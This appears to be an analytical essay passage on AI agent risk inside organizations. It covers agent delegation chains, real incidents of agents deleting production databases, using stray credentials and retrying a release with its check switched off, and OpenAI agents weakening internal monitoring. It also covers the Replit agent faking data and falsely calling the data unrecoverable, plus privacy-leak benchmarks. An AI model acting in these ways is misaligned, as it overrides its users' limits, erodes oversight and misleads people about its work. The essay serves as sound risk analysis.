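The paper illustrates this with an agent whose user has asked it only to summarize invoices. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the job to a finance agent but doesn't pass on the read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can identify the account that made the request but can't detect that the user never authorized a payment.

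A company could prevent this by passing the restriction along with the job, so that the finance agent receives a read-only credential. This would be safer than asking each agent to remember the limits, because the payment service would reject the request whatever the agents had concluded. The restriction would apply equally to requests from inside and outside the company.

### Agents that trust other agents

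Without such a safeguard, much depends on how sceptically an agent treats requests from other agents. The early evidence isn't encouraging. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, and all of them carried out a harmful request from another agent, including models that had refused the same request when it came from a user or appeared in a document.

Seventeen of the 18 models were misled when the request came directly from a user, and 15 when it came from a document, so the evidence that agents place special trust in other agents comes from only a few models. All 18 date from July 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The study is stronger evidence that agents didn't protect each other than that they trusted each other more than anyone else.

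*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) measured the effect of trust more directly. In 1,488 chains of interaction, one agent asked for help from another that held sensitive information, and the researchers varied how much the agents trusted each other. Agents overshared more when they trusted each other more, although the size of the effect differed between systems. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) notes that trust also helps agents finish their tasks, so a company that made its agents suspicious of everything would lose much of the benefit of having several. The paper recommends that the system keep checking trust, be able to withdraw it, and use it to limit what each agent may do.

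People in an organization also rely on one another without checking everything. But employees signal the limits of what they know, as Dykstra points out in *Accountable partial understanding* (2026). They admit that they aren't sure or take a question to someone more senior, and their colleagues have learned to read these signs. Each handover between people gives someone a chance to express doubt. Current AI systems tend to sound equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they say, so one agent's guess may reach the next as a plain statement of fact.

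Problems between agents are easier to fix when one organization runs them all. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. An organization that runs every agent can change any of them on its own authority, but once other organizations' agents are involved, some of the necessary controls are outside that authority. The boundary is therefore useful for judging who can fix a bad handover, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the handover is safe. Much of the report covers failures among agents that a single organization controls.

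### Anthropic's incident-response agent

Anthropic has described a case in which a chain of this kind formed among its own agents. Clinton's team had built an agent to help respond to problems with the company's live systems. It could read logs from those systems, open a Slack channel and coordinate the response there, and draft a report afterwards.

Under the first of its four questions, the team rated this agent as taking in no untrusted content. It reasoned that an attacker would need to be an insider or have a compromised account to plant an instruction in Anthropic's own logs or Slack messages. The agent could read widely but could write only new documents and Slack messages. It couldn't edit, delete, change permissions or contact anything outside. The worst result the team could think of was that some mildly sensitive lines from the logs might appear in a Slack channel that few people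 could open. Every action went into the company's central security log, where the team expected to spot anything odd within minutes.

In November 2025, Anthropic moved its incident-response agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause of the problem before the human responder arrived. It had finished its assigned work, but its recorded reasoning shows it considering whether to fix the problem as well. It had no access to the code. Another Anthropic agent did, and took requests over Slack. The incident-response agent asked that agent to write a fix, and it did. A person reviewed the change before releasing it to the live systems. Anthropic's staff worked out from the logs how this had happened.

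Clinton concludes that the controls worked. The exchange took place in a Slack channel where people could see it, and the code couldn't go live without human review. By Clinton's account, the worst possible result was a proposed code change containing a line from the logs. Clinton argues that companies should restrict what an agent can access and do, and shouldn't rely on the current model being unable to think of something. Anthropic kept the arrangement, and its agents now routinely work together this way during incidents while people monitor them.

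That is a reasonable reading of the outcome, but the original assessment looks less sound. Permission to write Slack messages had always let the agent write to any other agent that read them, so the path to the code existed as soon as both agents were in place. Opus 4 hadn't taken that path, as far as Anthropic reports, and the team's worst case didn't include it. Clinton acknowledges that the episode expanded the agent's blast radius, but it would be more accurate to say that the blast radius was already larger than the team thought and a more capable model revealed it.

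The most important control, human review of code, also came from the other agent's setup. The team hadn't listed it among the limits on the incident-response agent because it hadn't expected that agent to need it. If someone had connected an agent to Slack that could restart servers without review, the incident-response agent could have used the same message-writing permission to get servers restarted. The revised worst case still seems optimistic, since it assumes that the reviewer would reject a harmful or mistaken fix, which a tired engineer in the middle of an outage might not do.

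Even the finding that there was no untrusted content may be wrong. People paste outside text into Slack, and software often logs the request that caused an error, which may contain text from an outsider. If these logs included such text, it could pass to the incident-response agent, then through Slack to the coding agent and into a proposed change, with every step inside the company. Anthropic says that the logs contain no personal information, but that does not rule out text from outsiders. Nothing suggests that an attacker did this, and the agent in the actual incident was trying to help.

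This episode shows that an agent's reach can grow in practice while its list of permissions stays the same, though one well-intentioned case can't show how often agents will find routes that their owners overlooked. A company should therefore redo the assessment when it upgrades a model or connects another agent to a channel that existing agents can write to. It is safest to treat permission to instruct an agent as permission to do whatever that agent can do without further approval. The wholesaler's office agent can pass jobs to the release agent, so it would count as able to change the website, and the company would have to decide whether it wanted that before any unreviewed code was released (g).

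## How much damage can an agent do when nothing leaves the organization?

Besides losing secrets, an organization can end up with wrong records or with systems that don't work. Security specialists call these losses of integrity and availability, and controls on where data goes do little to prevent them. At the wholesaler, changing a supplier's bank details (e) makes a record wrong, deleting the production database (f) stops the company taking orders, and releasing unreviewed code (g) could do both.

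### Five kinds of damage

Deletion is the simplest kind of damage. An agent that is allowed to write to a database can often delete from it too, and one command can remove everything. The command goes to the company's own system, so a control that checks destinations doesn't flag it.

Corrupted records are harder to notice. An agent that misreads a price list might write 300 wrong prices into the correct table. These requests differ from correct updates only in their values, which a destination check doesn't examine. Agents also sometimes invent data, and invented figures in a company's records would look just like real ones. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that couldn't find earnings figures for a California county and made some up.

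An agent can also cause an outage without destroying any data, by changing a setting or shutting down the machines a program runs on. Administrators send similar commands to the same machines every day.

An internal edit can lead to an unwanted commitment. Suppose the wholesaler's stock agent enters 4,000 pallets in the stock spreadsheet instead of 40. That night the ordering program reads the number and sends an order to an approved supplier. If the supplier accepts the order in good faith, it may be able to hold the company to it. OpenAI's example of an invoice agent that renews a subscription involves the same kind of harm, though none of the real incidents below does.

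An agent blocked by a check might skip it, widen its own permissions or switch off a log, all within the company's systems. This may do no damage at first, but it makes the next mistake more likely to get through or harder to trace. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents working on internal coding tasks had weakened its monitoring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

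### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app this way when the agent deleted its live database. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce it.

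The agent used its ordinary access to the project's database. The app's test and live versions shared one database, although Lemkin's team had assumed they were separate, so a command run during development destroyed real data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). Replit then began automatically separating development and live databases and limiting the agent to the development one by default.

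The agent had also corrupted records by faking data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the company's production database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS's founder published an account the next day, and Railway, which hosted the database, published its own soon afterwards. The founder and Railway disagree about who was to blame but agree on how the deletion happened.

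In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It needed a token for this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete production data.

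Crane blames Railway for issuing tokens with unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could already create narrower tokens, but concedes that the broadest kind was the easiest to create. Either way, a token made for a minor job was enough to erase the company's main database.

A destination check would probably have allowed the request. It traveled over the internet, but it went to the company's own hosting account, which any list of approved destinations would almost certainly include. Railway's system received a valid token and carried out the deletion, as it would have for any automated script.

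### Amazon, December 2025

Another case happened in December 2025. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. This caused a 13-hour outage of one service in parts of mainland China.

Amazon denies that AI was to blame. It attributes the outage to a misconfigured role that had broader permissions than it should have, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The affected service, Cost Explorer, helps customers track their spending. Amazon says the outage affected only one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption.

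Both explanations could be true, since Kiro may have chosen to issue a command that the role then allowed. In its statement, Amazon doesn't address whether Kiro issued the command. The evidence for a second outage is weaker. Employees told the newspaper that another Amazon coding assistant was involved in one, according to The Decoder, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false".

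### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic has published examples from an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents, including the deleted branches and the attempt on a production database mentioned earlier. It doesn't say when these incidents happened, how much damage they did or how anyone repaired it. Still, the examples come from a company with strong reasons to understand its own agents.

In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Deleted branches can often be recovered from a colleague's copy, but someone has to notice that they are missing.

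Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anyone who could read the token on the cluster could have used it to act as the engineer on GitHub, a service that stores code. Cancelling a token takes minutes, but finding out whether anyone has used it takes longer.

The attempt on the production database involved migrations, which change a database's structure. If a migration removes a column, a second migration can restore the column but not the data it held.

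In one of the log's smaller tasks, an agent asked to "cancel my job" searched a shared cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. In another, a release failed a check and the agent retried it with the check turned off. Anthropic built auto mode to block actions like these, though it misses some.

### What the cases have in common

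PocketOS had four weaknesses that also appear, in different combinations, in the other cases. Test work and live work weren't properly separated, as at Replit. The agent misjudged how far its command would reach, as in the case of the old branches. The command took effect immediately, with no built-in way to undo it. And the agent used a credential created for a different purpose. In a similar case in Anthropic's log, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

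Amazon's agent, if Kiro was responsible, didn't need a stray token, because its role already gave it too much access. The Replit agent also had all the access it needed. Keeping stray tokens away from agents would help in some cases, but companies also need to check what agents can do with the access they were meant to have.

Written instructions failed to prevent either database deletion. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and Crane says his agent had explicit safety rules in its project settings. Limiting the agent to a separate database, as Replit decided to do, is a better protection because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

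Some of the most widely repeated details are much less useful. Both agents produced apologies when questioned, and Crane presents his agent's apology as a confession, but a model's explanation may not describe what caused the action. The Replit agent, which wrote that it had "panicked", also falsely told Lemkin that his data was unrecoverable. One deletion cannot establish that a particular model or coding tool is worse than its rivals.

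### Why public incidents give no rate

These cases show that an agent can do serious damage through permitted internal actions. A company can't use them to estimate how often such damage happens, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble.

Counting more incidents doesn't show how common they are, because the rate also depends on how many sessions agents ran. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, a company that sells data security software, counts 188 in which agents caused damage without an attacker. METR's 44 cases would be a rate of about one in 23,000 if they came from a million agent sessions, and about one in 23 million if they came from a billion.

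The reported cases aren't a random sample. OpenAI published its first incident reports under a new framework in September 2026, after admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still keep incidents to itself. Forlini also reports that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical until months later.

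Other reported incidents may not have involved an agent. In October 2026, newspaper sources claimed that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a Swedish reality series weeks before its premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The public evidence doesn't show who was right, so the case shouldn't count as agent damage.

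Entries in incident databases can also become outdated. The OECD's entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss", but Railway later recovered the data. Another entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), describes the deletion of entire operational databases, but the OECD labels its assessment as AI-generated, so the entry is weak evidence on its own.

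Formal reporting would help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation, healthcare and industry collect data on near misses as well as accidents, which lets investigators look for patterns. A company can also count its own agents' actions from its logs. But a clean record is limited evidence about rare disasters. If agents have completed 10,000 tasks without a catastrophic deletion, the true rate could be as high as about one in 3,300, at the 95 percent confidence level. If such a deletion would cost $1 million, the expected loss could be as much as $300 per task.

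Better models don't necessarily reduce the total risk, because companies also give them more access. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. In its view, failures have become less likely, but each could do more damage. If the chance of failure halves but the damage from each failure triples, expected harm rises by half.

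### Can the company just restore a backup?

Someone who favours the boundary as a proxy for risk can accept that internal damage happens and still consider it the lesser risk. The organization owns the affected systems, so it can stop the agent and restore a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer list to an outsider.

The cases partly support this, since both deleted databases were restored. The table includes TV4 because it is informative about backups even if no agent was involved.

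| Case | What came back | What recovery took | Who else it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The deleted data | A manual recovery that the agent had said was impossible | No reported harm to customers |
| PocketOS | A three-month-old copy, and later the full database | More than 30 hours without knowing whether full recovery was possible | Car rental firms and their customers |
| Amazon | The service | 13 hours | Users of Cost Explorer in one region |
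| TV4 (cause disputed) | Raw footage, but not the edit | Editing the whole season again | Viewers, with the premiere delayed to 2027 |

The cost of recovery depends mainly on how old the newest good copy is and how long it takes to restore. Suppose the wholesaler backs up its orders at midnight and the agent deletes the database at 4 p.m. The company loses 16 hours of orders even if the backup works perfectly. If it has to re-enter 400 orders at $5 each, the work costs $2,000, plus any sales lost while the system is down. That loss is a nuisance, but it could be a crisis if the newest backup were three months old.

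PocketOS thought it had newer backups, but Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one command appeared to delete both. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. Nobody could tell Crane this during the first 30 hours, so he spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails before the full recovery, which Tom's Hardware also reported.

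A backup is therefore good protection only if the agent can't delete it, even with any credential it might find. The backup also has to work. Prada (2026) reports in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* that the broadcaster TV4 blamed a failed backup for having to edit the season again.

Delaying deletion often takes less work than restoring a backup. Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion through its dashboard, but deletions requested directly by software, including the agent's, took effect at once. Railway has since applied the same delay to both. The delay would have made the PocketOS deletion easy to reverse, because Crane noticed it within minutes. It would help less with data nobody checks over a weekend, since a deletion at 5 p.m. on Friday would become permanent at 5 p.m. on Sunday.

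Backups and delayed deletion offer little protection against corrupted records. If the wholesaler keeps backups for 30 days and discovers after 45 that its agent has been entering wrong prices, every backup contains some of the errors. Even if it had kept an older copy, restoring it would discard 45 days of correct entries along with the bad ones. Staff would have to check the agent's changes one by one, and by then the company would have sent out invoices based on them. Taking away an agent's permission to delete, as Claude Cowork lets users do for particular folders, doesn't solve this if the agent can still overwrite a correct file with a wrong one.

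Customers may also suffer before the company can repair the damage. On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Some of PocketOS's newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to sort out.

An agent that never contacts outsiders can still expose them to risks they haven't agreed to bear, as happened with the rental firms and their customers. The lack of agreement was an argument for treating outside actions more cautiously, but it applies to some inside actions too. A company that owns a database can decide how much risk to take with its own money, but it should count the losses of everyone who depends on that database. If the wholesaler's order system fails on a Thursday, the shops it supplies may run out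 of stock by the weekend, and restoring the database on Monday won't recover their lost sales.

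## Is giving information to a colleague safer than giving it to an outsider?

Once a colleague has read a confidential file, the company can't undo the disclosure the way it can restore a deleted database. A boundary-based control that checks only whether recipients work at the company would still allow the disclosure, even though most companies keep some records from most of their own staff.

### Why organizations keep secrets from their own members

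Colleagues are often the people best placed to misuse some kinds of confidential information. Knowing a colleague's salary affects how people bargain with their employer. A medical or disciplinary file could influence a manager who decides on promotions, and an employee who learns of an unannounced takeover can buy shares or tip off a friend. Legal advice carries a different risk, because it may lose its protection in court if a company circulates it widely.

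Professional firms also have clients with opposed interests. In the university lecture *The Chinese Wall Policy*, Young gives the example of a product liability lawyer who advises American Airlines. She might breach a confidence by also advising United Airlines, but she could advise McDonald's without a conflict.

The usual safeguard is a need-to-know rule, which lets people read a record only if their work requires it. For example, a payroll clerk can open the salary file, but the more senior head of sales can't. Microsoft's *Governance in the age of AI* recommends this rule for highly confidential items. For other material, it suggests making sharing within the company easier and using reports to catch oversharing afterwards.

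A fixed list of who needs which information doesn't work well when clients are rivals, because whether an analyst may see one client's plans depends on whose plans the analyst has already seen.

### The Chinese wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalizes the financial industry's answer. A firm puts all its information about each client into a dataset, then groups the datasets of competing clients into a "conflict of interest class". An analyst may open a file only if they have already opened files in the same dataset or have opened nothing in that class.

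Suppose a firm advises two rivals, Oil Company A and Oil Company B, and also a bank.

1. A new analyst has read nothing, so she may open any client's files. She chooses Oil Company A.
2. She asks for the bank's files. The system allows this, because the bank is in a different class.
3. She asks for Oil Company B's files. The system refuses, because she already has information about its rival.

If she had started with Oil Company B, the system would have blocked her from Oil Company A's files instead. Brewer and Nash imagine that an analyst falls ill and managers want a colleague to take over. That is safe only if the colleague hasn't already opened a competitor's files, and a need-to-know list doesn't record which files someone has opened.

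The reading rule doesn't stop information from reaching an analyst indirectly. Suppose a second analyst works on Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's dataset, the second can read them there, although neither has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that an analyst may write to a client's dataset only if she can't read identifiable information about any other client. Information that the firm has disguised well enough to hide its source can be shared freely.

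The writing rule is so strict that the first analyst, who can read about two clients, can't write to either dataset. A general-purpose office agent that reads every client's files couldn't write to any of them. The firm could run a separate agent for each client, which is much cheaper than hiring an analyst for each. But Brewer and Nash insist that the rules apply to the human user, not to each program, because otherwise a person could read both rivals' files by using two programs. Two agents that report to the same analyst would therefore need to share one access history.

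All these people work for one firm, so a control that checked only for outside recipients would allow every step, including the leak through the bank's dataset.

### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposes a more general test for personal information, which is whether sharing it follows the norms of the setting in which it is shared. On this view, a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up some secrecy but loses no privacy, because sharing them is appropriate in that setting.

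Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", the terms on which it moves. For example, the subject may consent, the recipient may agree to keep the information confidential, or the law may require disclosure. Changing any of these five can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

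Suppose a warehouse worker at the wholesaler tells the company's nurse that she has epilepsy. The nurse writes a note with the worker's diagnosis and medication, and the worker agrees that her neurologist should have it. The nurse asks the office agent to send the note.

| | Note to the neurologist | Same note to her manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Company nurse | Company nurse |
| Recipient | A doctor outside the company | A manager inside the company |
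| Subject | The worker | The worker |
| Type of information | Diagnosis and medication | Diagnosis and medication |
| Terms | In confidence, for her care | In confidence, for her care |
| Verdict by the boundary | Hold for approval | Allow |
| Verdict by contextual integrity | Appropriate | Violation |

Judging risk by the organizational boundary gives the wrong answer in both cases. The manager may still need to know, for example, that the worker shouldn't drive a forklift for now. The nurse could send that restriction without the diagnosis, which would change the type of information and probably make the message acceptable. If the worker asked the nurse to explain her condition to the manager, the information would be shared on different terms, and even the full note might be fine.

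Established norms can be bad, so Nissenbaum treats them as a starting point. A new practice may override them if it better serves the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Health care, for example, suffers if patients lie to their doctors or avoid them, as they may if they fear that their records will reach the wrong people. This can endanger others too. Nissenbaum also accepts that patients' wishes should sometimes give way, as when public health officials need information to contain a disease.

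Contextual integrity has limits as a guide for agents. It covers personal information, so it has to be extended to cover a takeover plan or a client's prices. It distinguishes appropriate flows of information from inappropriate ones but doesn't estimate how much harm an inappropriate flow does. It also takes more information to apply than checking whether the recipient is a colleague, because the terms on which a worker spoke to a nurse may not be written down. Its usefulness therefore depends largely on whether the agent can work out the norm for itself.

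### How well agents keep workplace confidences

The most relevant test, *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), compares messages inside a company with messages to outsiders. It gave nine models 125 simulated office tasks, such as finding information in emails and meeting notes and sending it to someone. Each task normally included four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't see. The tasks covered five directions of communication, with 25 tasks for each. The table shows simple averages of the nine models' results.

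| Direction | Tasks with any leak | Sensitive items leaked | Needed items delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, to a superior | 40% | 20% | 88% |
| Lateral, to a peer | 36% | 16% | 85% |
| Diagonal ("cross-organizational") | 30% | 15% | 82% |
| Downward, to staff | 21% | 10% | 87% |
| External | 23% | 8% | 89% |

The models leaked about 15 percent of the sensitive items across the four internal directions, nearly twice the external rate. Eight of the nine leaked less to outsiders than they did on average to insiders. The models also delivered slightly more of the needed information to outsiders than to anyone else, so the lower leak rate didn't come from saying less. Downward messages were about as safe as external ones, so the models seem to have responded to rank as well as to the boundary.

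A rule that checks only messages leaving the organization adds human review where these models were already relatively careful, but misses messages from a worker's agent to the boss, where they leaked most.

The comparison used only 25 tasks in each direction, and the secrets differed from task to task, so the researchers didn't measure how agents handle the same secret with a colleague and with an outsider. Some internal cases may have been harder to judge. The models are also old by now, with GPT-5 among the newest.

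GPT-5 leaked more under ordinary instructions that stressed the task's importance and asked for thoroughness. When the user also listed useful sources without screening them, the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled, and the agent delivered less of what the recipient needed. When asked to consider the sender's and recipient's roles before sharing each item, it leaked in 22 percent of tasks instead of 28 percent, but delivered 85 percent of the needed items instead of 93 percent.

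Newer agents still leak information in tests designed to elicit leaks. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks across applications such as email, documents and calendars. The researchers protected a piece of information only if a language model judged its disclosure inappropriate from three viewpoints, ranging from strict to relaxed about privacy. The instructions never asked for protected information, but they included normal office pressures, such as a request to make a briefing self-contained. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the lowest leak rate, at 32.5 percent of tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software leaked in 94.4 percent.

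One of the tasks closely resembles the nurse's note. A recruiter asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send an update on a job candidate. The agent found a sensitive background check and included it in a message to the hiring manager, who didn't need it.

Guo and colleagues also found that agents leaked credit card numbers 17.1 percent of the time on average, but personal preferences 84.7 percent of the time. A card number is dangerous mainly in the hands of a criminal, who could be anywhere. Personal details are often more sensitive among people who know the person they describe, so agents may be least careful with the information that is most sensitive among colleagues.

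An agent can be useful without leaking information. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests. In one, the user wanted to send a colleague the office supplies list, and the agent added personal shopping from the same screen. On average, the agents leaked information in 67.9 percent of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 percent and included everything required in 81.2 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3 percent and included everything required in 96.6 percent. Three simple interventions reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points among runs where the agent attempted the task, and also made the agents more useful.

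Neither set of high percentages is a forecast of how often agents will leak information at a company, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios in which other models had leaked, and Guo and colleagues rewrote instructions to make leaks more likely. The differences between agents are more informative than the averages.

Writing the norms down probably helps. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites a test on 44,000 synthetic dialogues and emails in which models were markedly better at judging information flows when the relevant norm was explicit. Instead of asking its agent to be careful with sensitive information, the wholesaler could tell it that managers may receive work restrictions but not diagnoses. But what the agent sees around it can weaken the effect of such instructions. According to *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents became more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents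 do so. This is a reason to worry about company channels where several agents post.

### The Meta incident

In March 2026, The Information reported that an agent at Meta had set off a major security alert. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours some staff could open company and user data they were not authorized to see.

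Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Its spokesperson told Bonifield (*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026) that nobody had mishandled user data. The spokesperson also said that the agent had only answered a question, that it was labeled as a bot, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have made other checks. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified causes.

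Meta's defence is partly fair, since a person made the change that exposed the data and could have received equally bad advice from a colleague. But it doesn't support allowing internal posts without review. A forum reply from a company agent to company employees is about as internal as an action can be, and it still led to an exposure that Meta treated as serious. The engineer might have caught the error if he or she had seen the draft first.

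The outcome also shows why internal exposure can be less serious than external exposure. There was no evidence that anyone had used the access or made the data public. If the data had been on the open internet for those two hours, the exposure would have been much harder to contain.

### Assistants that find what people overlooked

An agent can expose confidential information to colleagues without changing anyone's permissions if those permissions were already too broad. Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its office software, can draw on files and messages that its user is allowed to open. According to Slashdot's summary of a 2024 Business Insider report, some companies' IT departments had given all staff access to systems such as HR software because choosing individual users was too much trouble. Few employees noticed this access until Copilot could search on their behalf. Some customers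 then found that ordinary employees could read HR documents or an executive's email.

The recipients in these cases had technical permission to see the files, so a check on access rights would also have let the information through. Before Copilot, the files were protected mainly by being hard to find. An assistant removes that protection without anyone changing a setting. Microsoft (2025) acknowledges that this kind of oversharing can force a company to pause its Copilot rollout, and advises customers to fix broad permissions while they deploy it.

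Oversharing within an organization can be serious even without AI. EDPB's *Norwegian SA issues administrative fine to the University of Agder* (2024) describes a university that had kept personal data in open Microsoft Teams folders since August 2018. Employees who didn't need the documents could find them by searching. The documents covered about 16,000 people and included national identity numbers, special exam arrangements and a list of Ukrainian refugees. An employee discovered the problem in February 2024. Norway's data protection authority treated access by the university's own staff as a data breach and imposed a small fine of about €12,700.

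In early 2026, a bug caused Copilot Chat to summarize emails labeled confidential, even though company policies excluded them. Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that the messages came from users' own drafts and sent mail, and that nobody gained access to anything they weren't already authorized to see. The bug therefore broke companies' rules for handling the messages, but it didn't leak them to colleagues.

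### When an internal leak does less harm

Giving information to a colleague tends to be safer than giving it to an outsider. Colleagues are usually bound by confidentiality terms, and the company can trace and delete what they received. An internal leak also tends to reach fewer people than a public one, and most colleagues have no use for most business secrets. If the agent mistakenly sends the wholesaler's customer list to the warehouse team, little is likely to happen, but a competitor who received it could use it immediately.

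These advantages matter most when the danger comes from outsiders and the company notices the leak quickly, and much less when the colleague is the person the secret was being kept from. Suppose that if her manager reads the epilepsy note, the worker has a one in 20 chance of losing a promotion worth $20,000, for an expected loss of $1,000. If the nurse mistypes an address and a stranger gets the note instead, the chance of comparable harm might be one in 10,000, for an expected loss of $2. These figures are invented, but the gap is plausible because the manager has power over her and the stranger probably doesn't know who she is.

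Deleting the note wouldn't help much once the manager had read it. Similarly, if an agent breaches the Chinese wall by showing Oil Company B's plans to the analyst who works for Oil Company A, the firm can erase the file from her computer, but it still has to consider taking her off the account. Other workers can be harmed too. If they hear that the nurse's notes reach managers, they may stop telling her about conditions that make their jobs dangerous.

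The risk of an unannounced takeover leaking depends more on how many employees know about it than on how loyal they are. If each employee who learns of it has a 1 percent chance of trading on it or passing it on, independently of the others, then telling three people creates about a 3 percent chance of a leak. Posting it where 200 employees read it raises the chance to 87 percent, even though nearly all of them would keep the secret.

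The wholesaler's payroll file contains both kinds of secret. If the agent puts it on the company wiki (d), the salaries could cause resentment for months, even if an administrator removes the page the next morning. A stranger would probably care little about who earns what. But the file also lists employees' bank account and identity numbers, which most colleagues would ignore and a criminal could use. Whether it is worse to post the file on the wiki or send it to a stranger depends on which columns the agent includes and who the stranger is.

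## Where does an organization end when its agents use vendors and cloud services?

Whether putting the payroll file on the company wiki (d) is an internal action depends on which people and systems count as inside the company. The wholesaler probably rents its wiki from a software firm, which may keep the pages on machines it rents from someone else, and a few of the wiki's readers may be contractors or auditors. The company has to decide which of these are inside before it can ask whether being inside makes an action safer.

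### Doubtful members

Contractors show how arbitrary the answer can be. Verizon counts independent contractors as internal and outsourced IT support as a partner. If the wholesaler hires one technician on a contract and gets another through a support firm, the two can do the same job with the same administrator rights, yet the first counts as internal and the second as a partner. This distinction is little help to an agent deciding whether to send one of them a password, though it may matter in a lawsuit.

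Verizon's definitions don't mention guests or subsidiaries. Suppose the wholesaler's shipping channel has 14 employees and one guest from the logistics firm. The channel belongs to the company, so a rule that checks only where the agent posts will treat every message there as internal, even though an outsider reads it. If a colleague later invites a guest from a second firm, the agent's existing permission lets it post to a reader nobody considered when granting it. Attackers can add guests too. According to The Record, an attacker got into a code-hosting account at the software company Salesloft in 2025 and created a guest user there.

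A parent company owns its subsidiary, but the subsidiary may have separate systems and clients who never agreed to let the parent see their data. Joining the two can also expose each to the other's weaknesses. Salesloft bought the chatbot company Drift the year before an attacker broke in and spent months exploring both companies' systems.

When a company uses hosted software, the vendor's systems can usually reach the data too, and many customers may use the service at the same web address. Most people would still call the software internal if the company decides who can log in, which is reasonable for everyday purposes.

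The shared address is a particular problem when employees use personal accounts at work. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) found that 67 percent of users reached AI services from company devices through non-corporate accounts. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal account may be using an approved laptop and the same AI service the company pays for. A control that checks the destination can't detect that the account is outside the organization.

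### Who runs the agent?

The company that supplies the agent's model is the hardest case. Unless the wholesaler runs a model on its own machines, an outside firm processes whatever the agent reads. If the agent opens the payroll file to correct a typo on the wiki, the salaries go to the model provider before the wiki changes. If sending data to any outside firm counts as crossing the organization's boundary, almost nothing such an agent does is internal.

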